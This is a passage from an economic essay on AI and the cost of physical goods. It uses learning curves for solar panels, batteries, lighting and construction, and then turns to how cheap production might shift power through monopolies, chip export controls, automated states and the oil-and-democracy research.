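
A new product can double its cumulative production in months, but an old one may take decades. Ford has built more than 40 million F-Series pickups. At a 20% learning rate, cutting the cost of an F-150 fortyfold, to $1,000, would take about 16.5 doublings, or 95,000 times as many trucks as Ford has made so far. That is 3.8 trillion trucks, more than 450 for every person alive. Ordinary learning from production will not get there. AI would have to cut costs much more with each doubling, or find savings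 that don't depend on building more trucks.

The formula describes a pattern without explaining it. Costs may fall as production grows because workers get better at the job, because research continues, or because lower costs make the product cheaper and so increase sales and production. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes for electric-car batteries in *Drive Down the Cost*, using data from 13 countries. After controlling for technological progress, larger factories, input prices and experience in assembling cars, they found a learning rate of only 7.5%. Learning of this kind explained nearly 36% of the fall in battery costs.

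### When materials flatten the curve

The simple formula implies that cost can fall towards zero for ever. If each unit needs a fixed amount of material at a fixed price, practice can reduce only the rest of the cost:

cost = floor + *a* × *Q*^(−*b*)

Suppose a product costs $100, including $20 of materials, and the other $80 falls by 20% with each doubling.

| Doublings of production | Cost with no floor | Cost with a $20 floor | Materials' share of cost |
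|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100 | 20% |
| 1 | $80 | $84 | 24% |
| 5 | $33 | $46 | 43% |
| 10 | $11 | $29 | 70% |
| 20 | $1.15 | $21 | 96% |

After one doubling, the two costs differ by only $4, which would be hard to notice among ordinary swings in price. After ten, the product without a floor costs less than half as much as the one with a floor, and an eleventh doubling lowers the cost of the one with a floor by only 6%. A forecaster therefore can't learn much about a product's floor from its early prices. The forecaster has to look at what the product is made of and judge whether its makers could use less of those materials or buy them more cheaply.

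### Why solar panels became 27 times cheaper

Solar panels are a good test because silicon was once so expensive. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, estimate that a silicon panel cost $29.07 per watt of capacity in 1980 and $1.08 in 2012, both in 2015 dollars. They divide the cost into silicon, other materials such as glass and metal paste, and plant costs such as labour, electricity and the wear of machines. In simplified form,

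cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (watts per panel × yield)

Working out what each improvement contributed is harder than it sounds, because they all happened together. Between 1980 and 2001, for example, the share of sunlight that a panel turned into electricity rose from 8% to 13%. If this had been the first change, it would have saved $11.18 per watt. If it had come last, when panels were already cheap, it would have saved only $2.55. Kavlak and colleagues avoid choosing an order by applying each change to an average of the cost over the period. The average is logarithmic, which makes the separate savings add up to the total fall. For efficiency, it gives

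$12.30 × ln(13/8) ≈ $6 per watt

The table shows how much of the total fall they attribute to each cause.

| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper non-silicon materials per area | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per area | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
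| Higher yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other changes in plant costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

The silicon in a solar panel cost $10.88 per watt in 1980 and $0.14 in 2012. The fall came from several improvements rather than a single invention. Manufacturers cut silicon into thinner slices, wasted less of it and paid less per kilogram, while each slice produced more power. The 1980 silicon cost alone was ten times what a whole panel later cost per watt, so it would have been far too high as an estimate of the lowest possible price.

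The combined cost of materials per watt fell 29-fold, slightly more than the 24-fold fall in plant costs. This suggests that automation and better engineering can lower material costs too, at least when processing accounts for most of a material's price. Silicon comes from quartz, one of the most common minerals on Earth, and purifying it is the expensive part. The same fall would be much less likely for a scarce metal such as iridium.

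Even silicon ran short for a while. Solar companies used to buy material that chipmakers had rejected, but by about 2006 they needed more silicon than the chip industry did. The price of silicon surged between 2005 and 2008, until producers had built enough capacity. By 2012, materials other than silicon were the largest part of a panel's cost, at $0.56 per watt. By 2024, whole panels sold wholesale for less than that, at around $0.10 per watt, though many manufacturers were losing money at that price.

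Kavlak and colleagues credit research and development with more of the fall in panel costs than any other broad cause, followed by economies of scale. A typical factory could make one megawatt of panels a year in 1980 and 1,000 megawatts in 2012. Learning on the factory floor contributed less, mostly by raising the yield. Much of the familiar 20% fall per doubling therefore came from laboratory work and factory building.

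### A battery forecast that was too pessimistic

Battery researchers have tried to predict how far prices can fall. Hsieh, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning only buys you so much*, studied lithium-ion batteries containing nickel, manganese and cobalt (NMC), the type most carmakers outside China then preferred. They objected that ordinary learning curves could put the price of a finished battery below the cost of its ingredients. When they applied one published model to their own production forecast, it gave a 2030 price of $33 per kilowatt-hour of storage, less than the active materials alone would cost.

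Their model has two learning curves, one on top of the other. Chemical companies turn minerals into active materials, the parts of the battery that store the charge. As production grows, the cost of these materials approaches the cost of the minerals:

materials cost = mineral cost + processing cost × (growth in production)^(−*b*₁)

Battery makers then turn the materials into packs, whose price approaches the cost of the materials:

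pack price = materials cost + manufacturing cost × (growth in production)^(−*b*₂)

The processing and manufacturing costs are those of the starting year, and growth in production is cumulative output now divided by cumulative output in that year. From price estimates for 2010 to 2016, Hsieh and colleagues calculated learning rates of 3.5% for the materials and 16.5% for the packs. Active materials were only 12% of the pack price in 2015, so a floor would have barely shown in the data. They expected active materials to make up about half of the pack price by 2030.

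They predicted a price of $124 per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a range of $93 to $140 depending on mineral prices. Without a floor, they predicted $77 from the same data. These figures are in 2017 dollars, which the next table converts to 2025 dollars because American consumer prices rose by about 31% between those years. The 2025 prices come from *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), an annual survey by the energy research firm BloombergNEF.

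| Price per kilowatt-hour | 2017 dollars | 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2030, with a floor | $124 | $163 |
| Range of that forecast | $93 to $140 | $122 to $184 |
| Forecast for 2030, with no floor | $77 | $101 |
| Actual NMC pack in 2025 | $97 | $128 |
| Actual average pack in 2025 | $82 | $108 |
| Actual lithium iron phosphate pack in 2025 | $62 | $81 |

Even the NMC pack, the type they studied, was more than a fifth cheaper in 2025 than they had predicted for 2030. Its price had also fallen below $100 in 2017 dollars, a target they thought it was unlikely to reach. The main reason is probably that cobalt was cheaper than they expected. They assumed its price would rise by $13.30 per kilogram every year after 2016, to more than $200 by 2030, but it stayed far below $100 throughout 2025. Their lowest estimate for the pack, $93, assumed that mineral prices would stay at their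 2016 level. They considered a pack price that low quite unlikely, but it is close to what happened.

The average pack is even cheaper because many buyers switched to lithium iron phosphate (LFP), which contains no nickel or cobalt. Hsieh and colleagues had noted that Chinese battery makers were moving from LFP towards nickel manganese cobalt (NMC), but the market later moved back towards LFP. A whole LFP pack now costs slightly less than the $86 (in 2025 dollars) that their forecast implies for the active materials alone in a 2030 NMC pack.

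Nobody has clearly sold NMC packs for less than the cost of their materials, so in that sense material costs did set a minimum price. But that minimum was lower than forecast because minerals were cheaper, and buyers then switched to a battery with a lower minimum. Hsieh and colleagues were right that very low prices would require a different chemistry. They mentioned lithium-sulphur and other experimental batteries as candidates, but buyers switched to one that was already on sale.

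Competition as well as lower costs reduced the 2025 price. BloombergNEF attributes the fall partly to factories in China that could make more cells than buyers needed.

Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* reports that the average battery pack cost $117 per kWh in 2026, up 5%. This was only the second annual increase since BloombergNEF's survey began in 2010, and the firm had expected a fall. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) lists strong demand for grid-storage batteries, more expensive materials, Chinese taxes and American tariffs as causes. Prices rose 23% for grid-storage packs and 2% for electric-car packs. The average pack cost $88 per kWh in China and $145 in North America because of tariffs, taxes and the cost of setting up local production.

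Materials still matter a lot at these prices. In *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026), Tian Qingjun, an executive at the Chinese energy company Envision, said lithium carbonate had dropped from about 210,000 yuan a tonne to around 80,000. He expected this alone to cut the cost of a storage system by more than 15%. If he is right, lithium carbonate made up about a quarter of the system's cost at the higher price. He also said manufacturers would keep some of the saving as profit.

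A cheap raw material doesn't by itself make a product cheap. Sodium is far more abundant than lithium, but sodium-ion cells in China cost $80 per kilowatt-hour, according to Joule Post, against $58 for lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells. Sodium-ion batteries may have a lower minimum cost, but their prices are still far above it because their makers have much less experience and smaller factories.

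### A thousandfold fall in the price of light

Artificial light has become cheaper by a much larger factor than solar panels or batteries. A modern household bulb produces about a million lumen-hours of light in 50 days of continuous use. According to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, that much light cost about £34,000 in Britain in the 1300s and £2.15 in 2023, adjusted for inflation, a 16,000-fold fall. These prices include both energy and equipment.

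The American economist William Nordhaus measured the price of light in working time. HumanProgress, a website about living standards, reports his estimates that 1,000 lumen-hours took 5.4 hours of work to buy in 1800, 0.22 hours in 1900 and 0.00012 hours, less than half a second, in 1992. The working time needed fell by a factor of 45,000 in under two centuries. According to AIER, an American economic research institute, Nordhaus estimated that lighting became about 900 times more efficient over the same years. The remaining factor of 50 came from an hour's work buying more energy, partly because wages rose.

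Improvements to existing kinds of lighting explain little of this. British candles improved less than threefold in two centuries, from 28 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour of energy in 1700 to 80 in 1900, whereas electric lighting produces thousands. According to HumanProgress, filament bulbs gave 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 and about 14 in 1990, while the compact fluorescent bulbs of 1992 gave 68. Switching to fluorescent bulbs therefore raised efficiency by nearly as large a factor as a century of work on the filament.

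In an earlier switch, chemists found a way to make kerosene, a clean, bright-burning fuel, from coal or oil, so people no longer depended on tallow or whale oil. Nordhaus says in a radio programme carried by WFDD that a day's work bought about five hours of light from a kerosene lamp, compared with ten minutes in ancient Babylon.

Light became thousands of times cheaper without a similar fall in the price of lamps. A household bulb costs at least as much as a candle, but it gives about sixty times as much light, lasts for thousands of hours and uses little energy. People wanted light, and inventors could provide it in a completely different way. Shrinking the transistor did much the same for computing. A truck buyer may want transport more than a truck, so a new way of moving things could make transport much cheaper even if trucks stayed expensive. Someone who wants a chair or a house needs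 the object itself, so there are fewer ways to avoid the cost of its materials.

These falls were also slow compared with some forecasts for AI. The table compares the pace of the three declines, using an average battery price of $1,474 in 2010 from McKerracher of BloombergNEF. The last column shows how long each decline, at its past pace, would take to make something 40 times cheaper, which is the drop needed for an F-150 to sell for $1,000.

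| Product | Total fall | Average fall per year | Years for a fortyfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, 1980–2012 | 27-fold | 10% | 36 |
| Battery packs, 2010–2025 | 14-fold | 16% | 21 |
| Light in working time, 1800–1992 | 45,000-fold | 5% | 66 |
| Altman's halving every two years | forecast | 29% | 11 |

Only the transistor, whose cost fell by about 25% a year for half a century, comes near the rate that Altman asks readers to imagine for everything. Solar panels and batteries have been unusually successful, which is partly why researchers study them. The average yearly fall in cost across all manufactured goods would be much smaller.

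### Houses and factories that stopped improving

American construction, by contrast, became less productive. In *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (2023), the economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson found that value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Output per worker in the whole economy roughly doubled over the same period.

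Statistical error probably explains only part of this odd result. To measure real output, statisticians have to separate higher prices from more or better building. If they record the cost of thicker insulation as a price rise, for example, they make builders look less productive than they are. Goolsbee and Syverson therefore also counted the houses that builders completed per worker, which needs no price index, and found that this number was falling or at best flat too. A count of houses ignores improvements in quality, so the true record is probably somewhat better than these figures, but the unrecorded improvement would have to be enormous for construction to match the rest of the economy. Potter has compared measures ranging from the whole industry down to single tasks on a building site, and most of them also show little or no progress.

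The learning curve partly explains this. The United States has close to 150 million homes and builds roughly 1.5 million a year, so cumulative production takes around a century to double. Sites, local rules and designs also differ, so builders can reuse less of what they learned on the last job. None of this explains why productivity would fall. Goolsbee and Syverson also found that builders had become worse at turning materials into buildings. More productive producers usually gain a larger share of the work, but they found that the more productive parts of the country had not.

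American manufacturing did much better until recently. Output per hour in factories roughly doubled between the late 1980s and 2010, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, then changed little up to the mid-2020s. The bureau's broader productivity measure, which also accounts for machines and materials, grew by about 2% a year between 1992 and 2004 but shrank slightly between 2004 and 2016.

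Computers distort both the boom and the slowdown in manufacturing productivity. When a new computer is twice as powerful as last year's at the same price, statisticians count much of the difference as extra output, even if the factory ships no more computers. Computers and electronics therefore make up a large part of the earlier growth, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's accounts. When gains in computing slowed and more of the production moved abroad, total manufacturing productivity growth slowed too.

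Other errors work in the opposite direction. Nordhaus studied light because he suspected that official price indexes missed most of the fall in its price. They tracked the prices of lamps and fuel and largely ignored how much light people got from them. If the indexes also miss improvements in car safety or washing machine reliability, factories have improved more than the statistics show. Cheap imported parts can distort the statistics too, because an American factory that buys them can look more efficient when it has only found a supplier that pays lower wages.

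Even with these errors, it is hard to find a general fall in the resources needed to make ordinary goods. Most of the products that became much cheaper were new, sold in rapidly growing numbers, and left engineers plenty of room to change how the products worked.

### Was engineering the bottleneck?

People who expect much faster progress from AI can object that all of these costs fell while human engineers were scarce. A company could put its engineers on only a few problems, whereas AI could work on all of them at once. This is a serious objection to extending past trends, but it applies much more to some causes of past progress than to others.

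Solar power gives a rough idea of how far research and development alone can cut costs. Kavlak and colleagues class higher efficiency, larger wafers and lower silicon use as results of research and development. If an AI had brought all three to their 2012 levels overnight in 1980, and nothing else had changed, their cost formula implies that panels would have cost about $7.50 per watt, four times less than before. Panels actually became 27 times cheaper by 2012, and the rest of the fall came from cheaper materials, larger factories and higher yields.

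The fourfold figure slightly understates what AI could have done. Suppliers of silicon and glass employed engineers too, and better engineering would have lowered their prices. AI might also have raised efficiency above the 2012 level of 15.2%, though physics limits an ordinary silicon cell to about 29%, less than twice as much. But a factory a thousand times larger also needs customers, and for many years governments provided those through subsidies and purchase requirements. Cheap engineering would have made panels attractive to more buyers sooner, but the factories would still have had to be built.

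LFP batteries are a similar case. Researchers identified the material in the 1990s, long before the 2019 forecast that it undercut. Companies still needed years to improve the packs, build factories and persuade carmakers to use the batteries. AI could considerably shorten the work of improving packs, and might find better materials that human chemists have missed. Its effect on the other two steps would depend on construction times and on how quickly buyers trust a battery that has to last a decade or more.

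Construction costs depend least on engineering. Builders already know how to design an ordinary house, and even if the drawings were free, someone would still have to pay for site work, materials and permits. Construction's poor record of cutting costs is therefore good evidence that AI design alone won't make houses cheap. It is much weaker evidence about robots that can do the site work, because builders have never had a machine that could do jobs as different as framing a wall and fitting a sink.

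## Who gains power if goods become cheap to make

If a product becomes cheaper to design and make, the savings can go to its buyers, to the firm that sells it, or to the owner of a part or material that every maker needs. Who benefits depends mostly on how easily other firms can enter the market. People who own something that everyone else needs can also gain political power, because they can bargain with it.

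### Why a firm can't charge only the marginal cost

Suppose a company spends $2 million designing and testing a new pump, and each pump then costs $2 to make. There are 100,000 possible buyers. The most each would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $100, so each $1 increase in price loses the company 1,000 sales. The last column of the table shows the company's profit if AI cut the cost of design and testing to $20,000.

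| Price | Pumps sold | Profit, $2 million design | Profit, $20,000 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 98,000 | −$2 million | −$20,000 |
| $31 | 69,000 | about zero | $1.98 million |
| $51 | 49,000 | $0.4 million | $2.38 million |

At $2, almost everyone who wants a pump can buy one, but the company never recovers the $2 million it spent on the design. To break even, it has to charge about $31. A rival that copied the pump would have no design to pay for, and competition among several copiers would push the price towards $2. A company that expects this won't design the pump unless a patent, secrecy or some other advantage keeps copiers away for a while.

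Markets work more simply when supplying twice as many people costs at least twice as much, which DeLong and Froomkin call rivalry in *Speculative Micro*. But making 98,000 pumps instead of 49,000 raises the company's total cost by less than 5%. Drugs have the same cost structure. Independent Institute's *Speech given at "AdamSmith.Com"* says the first Viagra pill cost about $500 million and the second cost pennies, and defends Pfizer's monopoly on those grounds.

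At $51, the monopolist's most profitable price, 49,000 people go without a pump even though they would pay more than the $2 it costs to make one. DeLong and Summers considered monopoly and intellectual property important and very complicated issues for industries like this. They claimed that entrepreneurial firms can't create information goods that sell at their marginal cost of zero. According to the Kansas City Fed's record of the discussion, the economist Robert Hall challenged this and said their paper's "hostility to property rights" puzzled him. Firms do create information goods when the law lets them charge more than marginal cost, as most software companies do.

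Cheaper design doesn't lower the price by itself. A company with no rivals would still charge $51 if the design had cost $20,000, because the design cost doesn't affect which price earns the most. Cheaper manufacturing does lower the price, but only somewhat. If the pump had cost $40 to make, the most profitable price would have been $70, so cutting that cost by 95% lowers the price by only 27%.

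Cheap design lowers the price if it lets rivals in. In the economist Augustin Cournot's standard 1838 model, each firm chooses how many units to make, and all firms sell at the price that clears the market. If a design costs $2 million, the pump market can support only one firm, because two would both lose money. If a design costs $20,000, the market can support 20 firms, and the price falls to about $6.70. This assumes that each firm can design its own pump without infringing a patent. Cheap design also weakens the case for giving the first firm a long patent, since the firm has much less design cost to recover.

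Buyers have usually done well out of innovation. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, concluded that producers captured only a tiny fraction of the benefits of technological change between 1948 and 2001, about 2.2% according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. His estimate is strong evidence against the idea that inventors normally keep the gains. But it is an average over half a century in which rivals could generally copy or improve on a new product, and it measures the profits of innovators, not of people who own land or ore.

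### When everyone depends on the same supplier

If all 20 pump makers needed a part that only one supplier could make, that supplier could charge roughly $50 for it. Pumps would then cost at least as much as when a single firm made them all, and cheap design would have moved most of the profit from the designer to the supplier.

The input that stays scarce could be a chip, a power supply, a metal, a piece of land or an AI model that designs better than any other. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that leading firms might buy up sites for power stations or supplies of rare minerals before others recognise their value. A company with the best engineering AI could also buy factories, as Bezos reportedly planned to do through an industrial holding company alongside Prometheus. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if wages became a small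 share of income, most income would go to the owners of capital and land unless governments redistributed it. Ownership of capital and land is already much less equal than income.

Chip manufacturing is the best existing example of a scarce supplier. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* puts TSMC's share of the market for making chips to other companies' designs at 75%, up from 72% a year earlier. Samsung has 6% and the Chinese company SMIC has 5%. IDC's *Foundry 2.0* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes companies that make their own designs, and forecasts a 44% share for TSMC in 2026. Both figures cover old and new manufacturing processes. A commonly quoted estimate puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at around 90%.

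TSMC has competitors in making the most advanced chips. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung brought 2-nanometre chips to market in early 2026, before TSMC's first was due. But Counterpoint Research thinks Samsung still needs better yields to win many orders. All three companies also depend on ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines.

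So far, Nvidia keeps much more of the money from an AI chip than TSMC does. It sells a B200 for at least $30,000 and pays about $2,000 for the logic and packaging. Good chip designs and the software for them are evidently still scarce. If AI made both cheap, dozens of companies could bid for the same wafers, and we would expect Nvidia's margin to shrink while TSMC's grew. If both margins shrank, buyers would be getting the savings.

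### How a government can control access to chips

Governments can also gain power through scarce suppliers, even without owning them. In November 2026, the United States extended its controls on advanced chips to companies that rent them. The Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule says it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in other countries (BIS, 2026).

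Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. Exporters of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. Companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places count too. Data centres that already provided this much computing power have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions."

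The threshold for "significant" is 12 million points of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. A one-gigawatt data centre holds hundreds of thousands of chips. Linked data centres count as one, so operators can't avoid the rule by splitting work between them.

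The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. A Brazilian company may therefore need American permission to buy chips for an AI data centre in Brazil, even when an American company building one there does not.

Even if AI made excellent chips quick and cheap to design, a new chip company would still face these controls and need a factory that was allowed to make its chips. Under an earlier rule, a factory that receives certain advanced designs must presume the chip is a restricted data-centre processor, unless the designer has approved or authorised status or the factory can show otherwise. The November rule removes some of the ways to show otherwise, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

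This control may not last, because it gives Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from SMIC. The market for contract chipmaking grew by 36% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and SMIC kept its share, helped by local demand and orders that moved from overseas. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that SMIC is closing the revenue gap with Samsung. However, SMIC's most advanced processes are still behind Samsung's.

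### How small firms and other countries could gain

TSMC's customer list is also some of the best evidence that cheaper entry can give more companies a chance to compete. Most of the 534 companies on it could never have paid for their own chip factory. Chip design spread to hundreds of firms while manufacturing became more concentrated, and AI could push both trends further.

RepRap's open designs helped small firms enter the market for desktop 3D printers. Five former employees of the drone maker DJI founded the printer maker Bambu Lab in 2020. They could buy motors and electronics from the many suppliers around Shenzhen, which a similar team in a poorer country would have found harder. Bambu Lab soon outgrew most of its rivals, so a market that is easy to enter can still end up with one very large firm.

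These entrants didn't depend on AI that designs hardware. Under Control Robotics, which built a walking humanoid in less than four months, is a better example of what AI can do for a small team. But making a product that sells in the thousands is much harder than building one working robot, and there is little evidence yet that AI helps small teams do it.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives a broader reason why power might be dispersed. Even if the United States led in AI, most of the world's factories and manual workers would be elsewhere. American AI might direct workers in a German factory to build better robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany. If several AI companies competed for the work, the German firm might keep most of the gains. If only one company could do it, that company could charge a monopoly price and keep most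 of the gains itself.

Physical products are also hard to keep secret. Forethought thinks it would be unrealistic to stop other countries from buying a robot and taking it apart. This is a good reason to expect designs to spread, but taking a robot apart doesn't reveal everything about how to make it. For example, engineers have been able to study advanced chips for decades, but very few companies can manufacture them.

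### A state that needs neither workers nor soldiers

Factories that run without workers would also change the balance of power between countries. Binder argues that a small country with automated industry could field far more firepower than a populous one without it. If output doubles every year, a two-year head start gives a country four times the output of an otherwise equal rival.

The lead would be worth less at first. In Binder's account of the transition, the first doubling of electricity output takes about four years. At that pace, a country with a two-year lead would produce only about 40% more than its follower. Once both countries were doubling their output every year, the leader would produce four times as much, unless the follower had caught up by copying it. Forethought considers such copying the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow all the others. It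 thinks the leader could probably succeed only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, for instance after a small group had seized power.

Authoritarian countries might grow faster because they can make people consume less, which leaves more output to reinvest. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this advantage, along with a greater willingness to ignore environmental rules. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months, compared with about every 12 months for one that reinvests everything. After five years, the first would be eight times its original size and the second about 32 times, a gap equivalent to a two-year head start. The actual gap would be smaller, because no government could hold consumption at zero.

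In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could lose the race to human-level AI but still build industry faster than their rivals. That seems possible if factories take years to build and AI models spread quickly. But a high savings rate is not enough. In its last decades, the Soviet Union invested a larger share of its output than the United States and still fell further behind, partly because it invested badly. A democracy can also cut consumption sharply when it feels threatened, as Britain did in the Second World War.

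Binder makes a similar argument about power inside a country. Governments have needed people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, which has given citizens some power over their rulers. A government that got its revenue from automated factories and its security from machines would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Binder warns that "full automation could make every state a petrostate," comparing such a government to rulers who live on oil money.

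*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that governments depend on people to run the state as well as fund it. Officials can refuse an order, and the threat of a coup or an uprising limits what a ruler can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a dictator with loyal drones and automated offices would no longer need a coalition of human supporters.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI would make authoritarian states less secure, because governments control people largely by threatening to punish them, which doesn't work on software, and because automation would leave many citizens unemployed and angry. The inability to threaten software is a real problem for a ruler whose army runs on AI that somebody else might control. The argument about unemployment is weaker, because angry citizens are most dangerous to a ruler when they can strike or when soldiers refuse to shoot them, and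 automation would reduce both risks.

### What oil has done to democracy

Political scientists disagree about whether oil keeps authoritarian governments in power. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, is the best-known challenge to the idea. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in far more than oil, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with its own past, using data that go as far back as 1800. They found that a growing reliance on natural resources was not associated with authoritarian rule, and in many of their tests it was associated with more democracy.

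Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that between 1940 and 1980, countries with significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate as the rest. After 1980, countries without significant oil production became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. They attribute the change to governments nationalising their oil industries in the 1970s. Until then, most of the profits had gone to a few foreign companies.

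Cassidy (2015), in *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development*, used the location of sedimentary basins, where oil can form, to separate the effect of oil from that of government policy. He found that oil production raised income per person but increased corruption and held back democracy.

Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, found that 33 of 36 countries were more democratic ten years after their oil production peaked. Much of the world also became more democratic in those decades, but relative to the general trend among these countries, the gain after 15 years still averaged about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Government revenue fell and protests became more common, as we would expect if oil money had been buying support.

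Oil's effect on democracy seems to depend on how strong a country's institutions were beforehand. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compared 12 countries that experienced oil shocks with weighted combinations of similar countries that didn't. Most became less democratic in the long run than their comparison group, but those that were already highly democratic did not. Swenson and Schmoll likewise find in *Ballots over Barrels* that a huge oil discovery has not fundamentally changed politics in Guyana.

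Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, found a similar pattern within Brazil. The country shares out offshore oil royalties by a formula based on geography, population and oil prices, so local politicians can't influence how much their municipalities receive. Among about 950 municipalities, the money helped incumbents win re-election where institutions were weak. These incumbents hired more public employees and spent more on their campaigns. This is convincing evidence about how politicians use money they didn't have to raise in taxes, but it covers elected mayors rather than dictators.

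Together, these studies make Binder's warning plausible for countries with weak courts and legislatures, but less so for established democracies. They also suggest that it matters who receives the profits from automation. If private companies kept most of the money, the situation would look more like the oil industry before the 1970s, and the danger would come from the companies' influence over governments.

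Full automation could still be worse for citizens than oil wealth. Oil states need soldiers, police and officials, and most rulers spend some of their revenue to keep people content. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have used oil money to pay for public jobs and services. A ruler with automated factories could provide a comfortable life even more cheaply, but citizens would have little power to object if the ruler stopped.

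### Sharing the gains

People could have an income that doesn't depend on their work if they owned a share of what produces the goods. A national fund could hold shares in factories and AI companies and pay everyone a dividend, much as Alaska does with its oil fund. But a government can cut the payments. Alaska's governor halved the dividend in 2016 to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. Any such fund would be secure only if people could vote against leaders who cut the payments, as Alaskans could at the next election.

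Competition law could stop a company from buying all its rivals or tying up the whole supply of a part. It is less useful when the market has room for only one firm, as with the pump that costs $2 million to design. Regulators can't create a second ASML by breaking up the existing one. They could require a dominant supplier to serve all customers on equal terms, but TSMC and ASML are outside the jurisdiction of most countries that depend on them.

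Governments could instead build fabs, data centres or general-purpose factories and rent them to small firms. An advanced fab costs around $20 billion, however, and would still need ASML's machines. Public ownership without independent courts and auditors might also create the kind of state that Binder fears, since Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hinder democracy only after governments took control of the profits.

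Unlike most other taxes, a tax on resource rents needn't make the taxed good scarcer. If a mine earns $0.05 of rent per unit of ore and the government takes $0.04, the owner still has a reason to keep digging. But governments that can fund themselves from rents may neglect their ability to collect other taxes. Masi et al. studied 62 developing countries between 1995 and 2015 and found that this ability was weaker where resources were concentrated in places that are easy to control. Countries whose institutions limited executive power avoided this problem.

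*Position* argues that governments should tax AI tokens soon, while they still depend on their citizens. The timing makes sense, but a token tax would also make governments more dependent on revenue from AI, which is the danger the paper describes. The experience of oil states suggests that limits on how governments can spend the money would matter at least as much as the tax itself, and would be much easier to establish before the money arrives.
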